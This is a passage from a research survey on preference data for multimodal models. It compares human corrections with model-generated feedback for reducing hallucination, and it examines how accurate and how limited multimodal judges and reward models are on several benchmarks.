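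### Correcting only the wrong words

Sun and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two answers was better. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues had annotators correct a single answer instead. In one example, an answer gives the time on a clock tower as 11:50 and mentions orange and pink flags. The annotator changes the time to 15:26 and the flags to red, green, yellow and blue, and leaves most of the other words unchanged. The corrected answer and the original then form a preference pair.

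The method addresses two problems with whole-answer comparisons. Annotators often can't agree on which of two long answers is better when both contain mistakes, and the student can't learn what time the clock shows even from a clear choice. Yu, Yao and colleagues write the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer as $Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$, where $Y_p$ is what people want (such as accuracy), $Y_s$ is a superficial pattern that happens to correlate with better answers, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. A corrected answer shares most of its words with the original, so $Y_p$ accounts for most of the difference. But edits can leave their own patterns. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) warns that reward models trained on answers with deliberately inserted errors tend to learn what edited text looks like, and human edits might have a similar effect.

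The dataset has 1,400 prompts. The answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concern objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Training uses a weighted form of DPO. In place of the ordinary log-probability of an answer, the loss uses

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

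where $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the set of changed ones, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$ keeps longer answers from getting higher scores. With $\gamma = 5$, eight changed tokens in a 68-token answer carry 40% of the weight instead of 12%.

The student was Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model. Before using the corrections, Yu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a dataset of short human answers to questions about images. Their ablations on MHumanEval separate the steps:

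| Version of Muffin | Answers with a hallucinated object | Answers with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| VQAv2, then corrections with plain DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| VQAv2, then corrections with weighted DPO | 21.9% | 55.5% |

The paper's headline 34.8% reduction in hallucination is the fall from 33.6% to 21.9% in the first column. That reduction came from the corrections, since VQAv2 did not reduce object hallucinations. For hallucinations of all kinds, the reduction is 26%, and half of it came from VQAv2. The weighting made a difference of only three answers out of 146. One likely reason is that the words before the first correction are identical in both answers, so they cancel out of plain DPO anyway.

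LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on Sun and colleagues' 10,000 comparisons, still hallucinated in 72.6% of its answers on the same test, but it started from a different model. In a better-controlled experiment, Yu, Yao and colleagues changed only the training data and found that 2,200 of Sun and colleagues' comparisons worked about as well as 200 of their own corrections. *Learning What Matters* (2026) credits RLHF-V with showing that corrections are more efficient than rankings. However, the corrections were made to Muffin's own answers, while the comparisons were between answers from an early LLaVA model, according to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025). This difference may explain some of the advantage.

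### The same prompts, with a model as the labeler

In the RLAIF-V paper, Yu, Zhang and colleagues used the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset to train LLaVA-1.5-7B in three ways. The first row shows the model before training, and lower scores are better in the two Object HalBench columns.

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
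|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 54.5% | 27.8% | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| Human corrections | The uncorrected originals | 28.5% | 12.3% | 76.4 | 84.6 |
| Student's own, chosen by LLaVA-NeXT | Student's own | 10.1% | 4.7% | 80.1 | 86.1 |
| Human corrections | Student's own | 25.7% | 11.8% | 73.3 | 83.0 |

In the last row, using the human corrections as the preferred answers removed most of the advantage, even though they are more accurate than the student's samples. Yu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the student learned superficial differences between its own writing and the corrected text. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, where writing style hardly matters, training on the human data came within 1.5 F1 points of training on the labeler's data.

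Yu, Zhang and colleagues also looked at which models had written the answers that annotators corrected. The 1,400 answers in the original paper came from Muffin. In the public dataset, Muffin wrote 39% of the answers, the first LLaVA wrote 29%, three other models wrote the rest, and the student, LLaVA-1.5-7B, wrote none. To test whether these models make the same kinds of mistakes as the student, they correlated the models' scores across the eight question types in MMHal-Bench. The correlation with LLaVA-1.5-7B was −0.09 for Muffin and −0.08 for the first LLaVA, compared with 0.81 for OmniLMM. This evidence is thin because each correlation is based on eight average scores, each covering about a dozen questions. Leaving out the questions about attributes raises the first LLaVA's correlation to about 0.32.

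The RLHF-V results are better evidence for human corrections. Annotators corrected the student's own answers, and Muffin's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. This 76% reduction, which includes any contribution from VQAv2, is close to the 81% that LLaVA-1.5-7B achieved with LLaVA-NeXT's labels. But when Yu, Yao and colleagues applied the same data and method to LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9%. So human corrections seem to work well for the model that made the mistakes and much less well for other models.

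OmniLMM allows one more rough comparison. After training on human corrections with the RLHF-V method, 4.5% of the objects it mentioned on Object HalBench were hallucinated. Self-feedback reduced the figure from 10.9% to 2.9%. The two results come from different papers and probably from different amounts of data, but they suggest that self-feedback can at least match human corrections on this narrow measure.

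### Can a student learn from words it would never write?

There is a mathematical reason why corrections might be hard to learn from. In the notation used for the DPO loss earlier, the size of the training step on a pair is proportional to

$$\sigma\left(-\beta\left[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\right]\right)$$

which starts at 0.5. Suppose the student gives a correction a probability of $e^{-100}$, and training raises this to $e^{-60}$ without changing the rejected answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression drops to $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.018$. Training on this pair has then almost stopped, although the student is still practically certain never to write the correction.

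Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue from this that DPO can never teach a student an answer that the reference model gives almost no probability. *P²-DPO* (2026) repeats the argument and calls such learning mathematically impossible. That is too strong, because a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, and any particular long answer is very unlikely, even one the student has just written. It is more defensible to say that a student learns slowly through DPO from text that is much less likely, per word, than its own.

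Yang and colleagues propose OPA-DPO as a remedy. The student writes answers, and GPT-4V uses a reference answer to help it mark the errors sentence by sentence and make minimal corrections. The student then learns to imitate the corrected answers and the reference answers. This makes them on-policy, meaning that the student is now reasonably likely to produce them. DPO begins only after this training, with the fine-tuned student as the reference model.

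GPT-4V is the corrector in every ablation, so the ablations test how well a student learns from corrections and don't compare correctors. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses that contain a hallucination. The last column gives the share expected if imitation and DPO each removed the same fraction of hallucinations when combined as they do separately.

| Student and test | Before | Imitation only | DPO only | Both | Expected from separate effects |
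|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Object HalBench | 55.7% | 28.0% | 23.0% | 13.0% | 11.6% |
| 7B, AMBER | 34.7% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| 13B, Object HalBench | 51.0% | 31.3% | 32.7% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| 13B, AMBER | 31.8% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 12.8% | 18.5% |

Adding the imitation step nearly halved the hallucination rate in every row. Much of that reduction came from imitating better answers, but in three of the four rows the combination did better than expected from the separate effects. This supports the on-policy explanation, but not conclusively, because the imitation step also gave the student extra training on the same corrections. For 200 heavily revised answers, DPO alone hardly changed the student's probability of writing them, while the full method raised it considerably.

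Even so, the corrected data wasn't clearly better than a labeler's choices among the student's own answers. When Yang and colleagues retested the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model, it hallucinated somewhat more than OPA-DPO in descriptions (16.0% on Object HalBench) but less on MMHal-Bench (38% of answers, compared with 45%). It also mentioned more of what was in the images, with AMBER coverage of 50.4% compared with 47.9%.

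Another way to keep corrections on-policy is to have the student write them. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a list of its errors and had it revise its own descriptions. In a test on 200 descriptions, the student assigned GPT-4V's corrections a much lower probability per token than the originals, but assigned its own corrections about the same probability as the originals. After training on 5,200 pairs of original and self-corrected descriptions, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.4% to 12.2%, but AMBER coverage also fell, from 50.5% to 40.8%. Object detectors and two Qwen3-VL models of about 30 billion parameters found the errors, although Lim and colleagues label the feedback as coming from the model itself.

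Corrections can also remove an error that appears in every answer the student samples, while choosing among those answers can't. Human corrections are therefore likely to be most useful for the student's most consistent mistakes.

### Where human and model judgments go wrong

People are not very consistent when they compare whole answers. *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports comparisons of three answers to the same prompt. In about 14% of cases, people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4V did this in about 11% of cases. Flipping a coin for each comparison would produce such a cycle 25% of the time, so both rates are rather high. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by always choosing the longer answer.

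Training on a simple check against a reference answer can reduce hallucination more than training on a strong model's overall ranking. Zhang, Wu and colleagues had LLaVA models of four sizes answer the same prompts. GPT-4V ranked the answers for faithfulness and helpfulness, and an automatic check separately ranked them by how closely their noun phrases and sentences matched a reference answer. The model trained on the automatic ranking hallucinated in 35% of its MMHal-Bench answers, compared with 44% for the one trained on GPT-4V's ranking. The model trained on GPT-4V's ranking scored higher for conversation, 92.3 against 89.7, which fits that ranking's broader criteria.

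Accurate human labels can still train a model badly, as happened with M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 descriptions that Gunjal and colleagues had people annotate. Annotators marked subjective remarks, such as a sentence about the charm of a street, as "analysis" rather than as accurate or inaccurate. A reward model that counted analysis as accurate gave such remarks very high scores, presumably because they are easier to approve than factual claims. Treating analysis as an error in DPO lowered the share of truthful content in InstructBLIP's descriptions from 71% to 70%, while ignoring analysis raised it to 83%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that InstructBLIP often ends its descriptions with analysis, and that discouraging this made it keep writing after it had run out of accurate things to describe.

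One study tested GPT-4 as a grader of detailed image descriptions, giving it captions and object positions instead of the image. GPT-4 often missed hallucinations and marked down correct statements, so the study relied on people for the final evaluation.

### Cost and coverage

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest human dataset here and is much broader than RLHF-V. It has about 30,000 questions on images, video and safety. More than 50 annotators spent two months ranking the answers and explaining their choices, which produced 120,000 preference pairs. They scored helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics separately, and wrote a correct answer when all the existing ones were poor.

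Zhang, Yu and colleagues chose people to compare answers because GPT-4o did significantly worse at it than human experts. With their data and a modified form of DPO, LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved by 19.5% in conversation and 60% in safety. Safety is a good reason to involve people, since a count of false claims doesn't show whether an answer is harmful. But the answers came from much stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The student was also learning from better answers than its own, so the gains can't all count as evidence for human judgment.

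Annotators spent more than eight minutes on average on each question that called for a long answer. For the 9,575 such questions about images, that comes to at least 1,277 hours. At $10 an hour, the rate Yu, Zhang and colleagues paid for a different annotation task, each question would cost about $1.33, or 33 cents per pair if each question yields four pairs, the average. That is close to the 30 cents per comparison that Sun and colleagues paid. Collecting RLAIF-V's feedback on 16,000 prompts took 48 hours on eight processors. If each processor costs $2 an hour, that is about five cents per prompt.

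The difference between human and model feedback grows if the data has to match the student, because people would have to label new answers for every model and every round of training, while a model labeler can judge them each time. A compromise is to train a judge on human labels once and reuse it. Gunjal and colleagues trained their reward model on labels for InstructBLIP's answers, but it also helped other models when used to choose the best of 16 samples. Truthful content rose from 48% to 71% for mPLUG-Owl and from 81% to 83% for LLaVA. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) similarly uses a trained classifier to judge the student's own samples, then runs repeated rounds of DPO on the results.

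Editing answers, at least, no longer requires people or the best proprietary models. In *VaPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs by having a language model edit answers, aiming to avoid differences in style and length. Student models trained on open models' edits performed 99% as well as those trained on GPT-4o's edits.

### Combining the sources

Developers can combine human corrections with model feedback. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that adding the human corrections from RLHF-V to their model-labeled pairs further reduced hallucination on Object HalBench. They found the same when they added pairs from HA-DPO, an earlier method that they class as rule-based, although Yang and colleagues list GPT-4 as its source of feedback. The added pairs might help because they cover errors that LLaVA-NeXT misses, or because they make the training data larger and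 more varied. Adding the same number of model-labeled pairs instead would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments has people and a model label the same answers from the same student. In a fair comparison, people and the model labeler would choose between the same pairs of answers, sampled from one student on one set of prompts. The student would then train on an equal number of pairs from each source, with the same loss. A second experiment could have both correct the answers, to separate the value of human judgment from the value of correction. Both experiments should report results for equal budgets as well as equal numbers of pairs, because a labeler that is slightly worse per pair may still give better results for the same money. People who had not labeled any of the training data should judge the final answers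 for omissions as well as errors.

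## How accurate are multimodal judges, and what do they miss?

A model judge can cheaply label every new batch of answers, but the labels are only useful if enough of them are right. To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers give it an image, a prompt and two answers, one of which people have confirmed to be better, and count how often it prefers that one. Random guessing would be right half the time. Many judges tend to favor whichever answer comes first, so tests usually shuffle the order or show each pair in both orders.

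A judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on which pairs it is tested on. The same model can score above 95% on ordinary pairs and below 70% on difficult ones.

### Pairs that small judges get wrong

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed *VL-RewardBench* to be difficult. It has 749 pairs of answers about hallucination, 183 about general requests and 318 about reasoning problems. The hallucination and general pairs come from existing preference datasets. The researchers kept only pairs that four small multimodal models, with about 7 billion parameters each, all misjudged. People then checked the labels, which cut 3,785 candidates to 932. The reasoning pairs, which didn't go through this filter, are answers by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exam and mathematics questions. GPT-4o drafted their labels and people verified them.

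In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 67.2% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench and GPT-4o on 65.8%. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28.3%, far below chance, but it was bound to do badly because it was one of the four models used to pick the pairs. On randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models scored above 95%. A VL-RewardBench score therefore measures how well a judge handles hard cases and understates the share of training labels the judge would get right.

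Li, Wei and colleagues also report error rates above 67% for pairs that depend on whether an object exists or what it is, compared with an average of 41.8% for reasoning pairs. They conclude that perception limits judges more than reasoning does. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the perception pairs had to be misjudged by four small judges to be included. The 67% figure also can't apply to every model, since GPT-4o judged about two-thirds of the hallucination pairs correctly. The benchmark does show that small judges share many failures on very basic questions. Of the 895 errors that annotators classified, 531 concerned whether an object was in the picture.

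Larger models did better on some of these pairs. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL had a 74.1% error rate on counting, compared with 55.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version. On reasoning, using a larger model reduced the error rate by only 6 points on average.

### Newer tests and newer judges

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is broader, with 5,211 pairs covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. The best models of late 2024 scored 72%. But by February 2026, Wizwand's *Multimodal Reward Modeling on Multimodal RewardBench*, a page that collects published results, listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 85.4% and a specially trained 7-billion-parameter judge at 84.3%.

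While the benchmark was being built, experts read solutions to knowledge and mathematics questions that ended in the right answer and rejected 40% of them because the reasoning was flawed. Labeling by the final answer alone would have counted these flawed solutions as correct, which matters for judges that learn from answer keys, as VisualPRM did.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) raised the difficulty again. Three of its four tasks are about generated images. In the fourth, the judge compares 1,000 pairs of solutions to visual puzzles, and some solutions include sketches as well as text. The last column of the table covers the pairs most relevant to this report, in which both solutions are text and one reaches the wrong answer.

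| Judge | All four tasks | Visual reasoning | Text solutions, one with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 70.2% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9% | 66.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6% | 56.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.9% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 51.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 47.5% | 50.0% |

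The open models barely beat chance at telling a right solution from a wrong one. This suggests that a prompted 8-billion-parameter model can't reliably grade long visual reasoning. It doesn't contradict the success of small labelers that check one simple claim at a time, because these puzzles are hard and the judges graded whole solutions. People score above 90% on the benchmark, partly because Hu and colleagues dropped pairs on which their annotators disagreed.

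In the three image-generation tasks, judges did worse when both outputs came from the same model, by 5 to 13 points for the best judges. This would be a problem for on-policy training, where both outputs always come from the same model. But on the reasoning pairs, the gap was small or reversed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.7% on same-model pairs and 79.8% on the others, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on same-model pairs.

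A better model is not always a better judge. In the table, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has a slightly higher average than the 235-billion-parameter version. The supplement to the conference version of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) notes that a model may be good at producing outputs but poor at judging them, and *ViLBench* (2025) reports the same for models that grade visual reasoning.

Asking a judge the same question several times and taking a majority vote helps very little. With nine votes, the GPT and Gemini models gained about one point on Hu and colleagues' benchmark, and the Qwen3-VL models gained nothing. On VL-RewardBench, going from one vote to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6. Voting also makes errors more likely on pairs that a judge usually gets wrong. If a judge is right about a given pair only 40% of the time, a majority of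 five independent votes is right about 32% of the time.

### Errors planted on purpose

Two real answers usually differ in many ways, so when a judge picks the wrong one, it is hard to tell what it overlooked. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) therefore planted errors of known kinds. Their benchmark, FOCUS, has about 4,100 items, of which 1,726 are text answers about images and the rest are generated images. For the text part, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions about images and then altered its own answers in specific ways, such as turning a red car blue, moving a book from under a table to the top of it or adding a statue to a park. Annotators removed edits that were too obvious and classed 1,253 of the remaining edited answers as worse than the original and 473 as harmless, for example because the edit was only a paraphrase.

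Four strong models then judged the answers in three ways. In single scoring, the judge grades each answer separately and fails if it gives the flawed answer the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers and fails unless it chooses only the original. In reference-guided scoring, the judge grades the flawed answer with the original as a reference and fails if it gives full marks. Some prompts also required separate verdicts on criteria such as trustworthiness and visual grounding. The table shows failure rates on text answers with a real flaw.

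| Judge | Single, plain prompt | Single, by criteria | Pairwise, plain prompt | Pairwise, by criteria | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 27.8% | 13.1% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 24.6% | 22.8% | 14.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6% | 33.3% | 14.3% | 13.7% | 21.8% |

Across all prompts, including some with grading rubrics, failure rates ranged from 24.6% to 47.6% in single scoring and from 11.6% to 22.8% in pairwise comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked near the top of general leaderboards but was one of the weaker judges in plain pairwise comparison.

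With single scoring, the judges had most trouble with visual grounding (swapped objects, wrong attributes or positions, invented details) and with the meaning of a scene, such as calling a kimono a sari. Some of the visual grounding failures are forgivable, because 131 of the 500 edits in that category only make the answer vaguer or leave something out, such as changing "Tesla" to "vehicle". A judge looking for false statements would rightly find none in these. Pairwise comparison considerably reduced both kinds of failure.

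The figures above come from the highest reasoning setting that each model offers. Khan and colleagues also tried lower settings on the text answers and found that more reasoning improved single scoring but generally made pairwise comparison worse. They couldn't see the models' reasoning, so they don't know why. Judges sometimes mentioned an error in their written explanations but left the score unchanged, mainly in single scoring. Counting those cases as successes made only a small difference to the results.

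The results on harmless edits are a reason to read all these failure rates with caution. With a plain prompt and single scoring, the four judges changed their scores for 56% to 68% of the real flaws, but also for 50% to 57% of the harmless edits. In pairwise comparison, they chose the original in 77% to 88% of pairs with a real flaw. If Khan and colleagues counted the harmless pairs the same way, the judges chose the original in 78% to 88% of those too, so choosing the original is weak evidence that a judge noticed the flaw.

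Khan and colleagues suggest that judges tend to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. That can't be the whole explanation, because a judge with no basis for choosing would pick the edited answer about half the time. Perhaps the edited text reads slightly worse, or the judges penalize small losses of detail that the annotators accepted. The published failure rates don't measure how much more often a judge penalizes real flaws than harmless differences, which is the useful quantity for training.

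### One answer at a time or two together

Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison, which had clearly lower failure rates for prompted models on their benchmark. Some of this advantage comes from the test's design. The two answers are identical except for the planted edit, so comparing them reveals where it is. Two answers sampled from a student may differ in a dozen places, and both may be wrong in some of them. A judge may also notice a small flaw and still give the answer the same grade, whereas even a slight preference decides a comparison.

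Li, Wei and colleagues got the opposite result with LLaVA-Critic, the 7-billion-parameter judge whose feedback improved its students in the earlier experiments. On the VL-RewardBench pairs for which they could extract scores, the version that scores answers separately was right 52.9% of the time, and the version that compares them was right 47.4% of the time. Separate scoring was 9.1 points better on hallucination, but comparison did better on reasoning. Unlike the FOCUS test, this one used pairs of real answers and specially trained judges, and either difference could explain the reversal.

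Claim-level checking has some of the benefits of both approaches, because each claim shows the labeler where to look and the final preference still comes from a comparison.

### What training does for a small judge

Special training makes more difference to a small judge than any choice of prompt. *Learning What Matters* introduced VL-MDR, a judge built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each prompt, VL-MDR first predicts which three of 21 qualities matter most, such as object location, counting or harmful content. It then scores the answer on each and combines the scores:

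$$R(x, y) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \, \sigma(s_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the raw score for quality $k$, $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO, and the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1 and are zero for all but the three chosen qualities. Skywork-VL Reward starts from the same base model, so the first three rows of the table show what training adds. All the scores in the table are percentages of VL-RewardBench pairs judged correctly.

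| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 34.3 | 21.8 | 54.6 | 31.9 |
| Skywork-VL Reward, trained | 65.8 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 73.0 |
| VL-MDR, trained | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 |
| InternVL3-78B, prompted | 69.6 | 52.5 | 64.4 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 68.1 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

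Training raised the same 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32% to 73%, above that of an open model ten times its size and two proprietary models. Other small judges show the same pattern. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports 65.8% for a 7-billion-parameter judge that gives each answer a single numerical score.

The 41-point gain overstates the improvement, for two reasons. The prompted model starts well below chance because the benchmark consists largely of pairs that similar models judged wrongly, so the trained judges are 23 points above chance. Some of the test pairs may also have been in the training data, because four of the seven preference datasets used to train VL-MDR (VLFeedback, WildVision, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V) also supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench.

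Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found this kind of leak in RLAIF-V, whose pairs overlap with 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 usable pairs. Judges trained on RLAIF-V got 80% of those 326 right, compared with 60% to 64% for other judges, but had no lead on the rest. An 18-point advantage on about a quarter of the benchmark adds roughly five points to the overall score, which is enough to change the order of the top judges but far too little to explain the whole gain from training.

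Like the small judges in the earlier experiments, VL-MDR was trained with help from stronger models. Three much larger models, including the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, identified which qualities applied to each pair and checked the labels. Training used only the 321,000 of 414,000 pairs that passed this check.

Training may also help less with unfamiliar material. UnifiedReward, another judge based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 62.8% on VL-RewardBench but 55.1% on text-only solutions from Hu and colleagues' reasoning task, 1.4 points more than the untrained model. Hu and colleagues suggest that judges trained on the outputs of older models are less accurate on those of newer ones. This would be a problem for anyone who trains a judge once and keeps using it while the student improves.

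### Does a better score mean a more useful judge?

These benchmarks are useful only if higher-scoring judges lead to better results in practice. Li, Wei and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection. Two 7-billion-parameter models each wrote eight answers to every question from MMMU-Pro, an exam-style test, and six judges each picked the best one. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated strongly with the improvement they produced ($r = 0.946$ for one model and $0.914$ for the other). With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 with seven judges on four other tests.

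The correlation of 0.914 comes from only six judges, so by the usual approximation the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99. The benchmark also takes some of its reasoning questions from MMMU-Pro. *Omni-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of several media, reports a correlation of 0.94 with results on tasks similar to its own but only 0.72 on tasks unlike them.

Li, Fan and colleagues dispute the connection more directly. Their judges pass an image, prompt and answer through a frozen Qwen3-VL model and average the vectors that one of its middle layers produces for the words of the answer. A weighted sum of the numbers in that average gives the score. Only the weights are learned, and the 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 of them. The training pairs, which need no human labels, each consist of a caption from a public dataset and, in most cases, an altered copy, in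 which "a red fence" might become "a blue fence". The version based on the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, ahead of GPT-4o.

These judges were disappointing at selecting captions. Qwen3-VL models wrote 16 captions for each image, and the judge picked one. The table shows the share of chosen captions that mention an object absent from the image, averaged over two generators and two sets of prompts.

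| How the caption was chosen | Captions with an absent object | Judge's VL-RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, the generator's default answer | 37.1% | – |
| 8B judge trained on altered captions | 39.7% | 68.2% |
| 2B judge trained on the generators' own errors | 32.1% | 61.5% |
| Perfect choice among the 16 | 7.7% | – |

The judge with the higher benchmark score made the captions slightly worse than having no judge. The judge in the third row was trained on 3,462 pairs of good and bad answers from the generators themselves. It cut hallucination by 5.1 points on the CHAIR measure (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), even though it scored almost seven points lower on VL-RewardBench. The paper's abstract describes this judge as worse on every benchmark, but it did slightly better on the reasoning part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (53.9% against 53.3%).

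This gain comes from selecting among the generators' outputs, without training the generators. The judge's training labels came from answer keys and, for captions, from the object lists that CHAIR uses to score them, so the judge may partly have learned what CHAIR counts. When Li, Fan and colleagues left out all training pairs from one of the two caption tasks, hallucination on that task still fell by 4.1 points. They did not test whether the chosen captions were less informative.

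### How both findings can hold

Much of the disagreement comes from which judges the two groups compared. Scores on VL-RewardBench in 2024 ranged from 28% to 67%, and over such a range almost any sensible measure will put the best judges ahead of the worst. The judges in the table above differ by less than seven points. Suppose that a judge's usefulness on a task is its benchmark score plus an independent part, specific to the task, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the benchmark scores have a standard deviation of $s$ points, their correlation with usefulness is

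$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 25}}$$

The correlation is 0.95 with $s = 15$ and 0.51 with $s = 3$. The benchmark is equally informative in both cases, but when judges have similar accuracy, which one is more useful often depends on the task-specific part.

Li, Fan and colleagues trained two judges on different halves of a set of altered captions, one with edits that the CLIP model could detect and one with edits that it could not. The judges had nearly the same accuracy on five categories of the first Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%). On VL-RewardBench, however, one judge scored 6.4 points higher on hallucination and the other scored 6.6 points higher on reasoning. An overall score can hide such differences, which matter to a developer who needs a judge only for reducing hallucination.

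Picking the best of 16 captions is also a different task from judging benchmark pairs. When Li, Fan and colleagues planted single errors in real captions, every judge preferred the original over its altered copy at least 93% of the time. The same judges could not find the most truthful of 16 different captions, because the effect of one error on the score was small compared with the ordinary variation among captions. A mathematical result in the paper helps to explain this. In an idealized version of the training, the best possible score for an answer $y$ to an input $x$ is

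$$s^*(x, y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\bar q(y \mid x)} + C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the answer among original captions, $\bar q$ is its probability among altered ones, and $\beta$ and $C$ are constants. The score reflects how unlike an altered caption the answer looks. Nothing in it measures how wrong the answer is, so two captions that both look natural can get similar scores even if one contains three more errors. Training on the generators' own successes and failures replaces $\bar q$ with the mistakes the judge will actually have to catch.

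The kind of question also matters. A strong judge can work out the answer to an exam question itself, so its general ability helps it both on the benchmark and in use, but a long caption has no single right answer to work out. Li, Fan and colleagues' results on questions with short answers were mixed. On a set of hard questions that the 8-billion-parameter generator often answered wrongly with high confidence, their 2-billion-parameter judge raised accuracy from 64.8% to 77.6%, while the 8-billion-parameter judge, which has the higher benchmark score, raised it to 74.0%. A judge with no training, which picks the answer a 2-billion-parameter model gives the highest probability, reached 76.0%.

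Benchmark scores are therefore reasonable for ruling out very poor judges. To choose between two good ones, a developer would do better to label a few hundred of the student's own answers, using people or a reliable automatic check, and see which judge agrees with those labels more often.

It is less clear whether the choice of judge matters as much for training. Li, Fan and colleagues also trained the 2-billion-parameter generator with DPO on pairs of its own answers, using three kinds of labels. The share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with a judge's labels, 41.4% with verified labels from answer keys and object lists, and 41.2% with random labels. The share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 8.3% to 7.9% with the judge's labels, 7.3% with the verified labels and 8.2% with the random ones, so on this measure the verified labels did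 best and the random ones had almost no effect. The update was small and each result comes from one run, but the experiment suggests training a copy of the student on the same pairs with random labels, a simple check that most studies of model feedback omit.

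## Do judges share the blind spots of the models they train?

A student model learns only from the errors its judge catches. The judge's benchmark accuracy doesn't show which of the student's errors it will catch, because the mistakes in the benchmarks come from other models or, as in the test by Khan and colleagues, from deliberate edits.

Suppose a student model makes 100 errors. Sixty are of kinds the judge also finds difficult, such as which way a dog is facing, and the judge misses 70% of them. The other 40 are of kinds the judge handles well, and it misses 20% of those. It therefore catches 18 errors in the first group and 32 in the second. If training removes only those 50, the student's error count halves, but the difficult kinds grow from 60% to 84% of its errors (42 of the remaining 50).

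How many of the remaining 50 errors the same judge can catch depends on why it missed them. If its misses are random, a second pass catches 30% of the 42 and 80% of the other 8, or 19 in total. If it misses the same errors every time, it catches none and scores the student as error-free. A different judge that catches half of the errors in each group, and so has the same average catch rate over the original errors, would catch 25.

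A shared blind spot is a kind of visual error that the student makes and its judge misses. It could arise if both models use the same or similar vision encoders, were trained on some of the same instruction data, or have language models that learned the same associations, such as a fork next to a knife.

### Pictures that an encoder confuses

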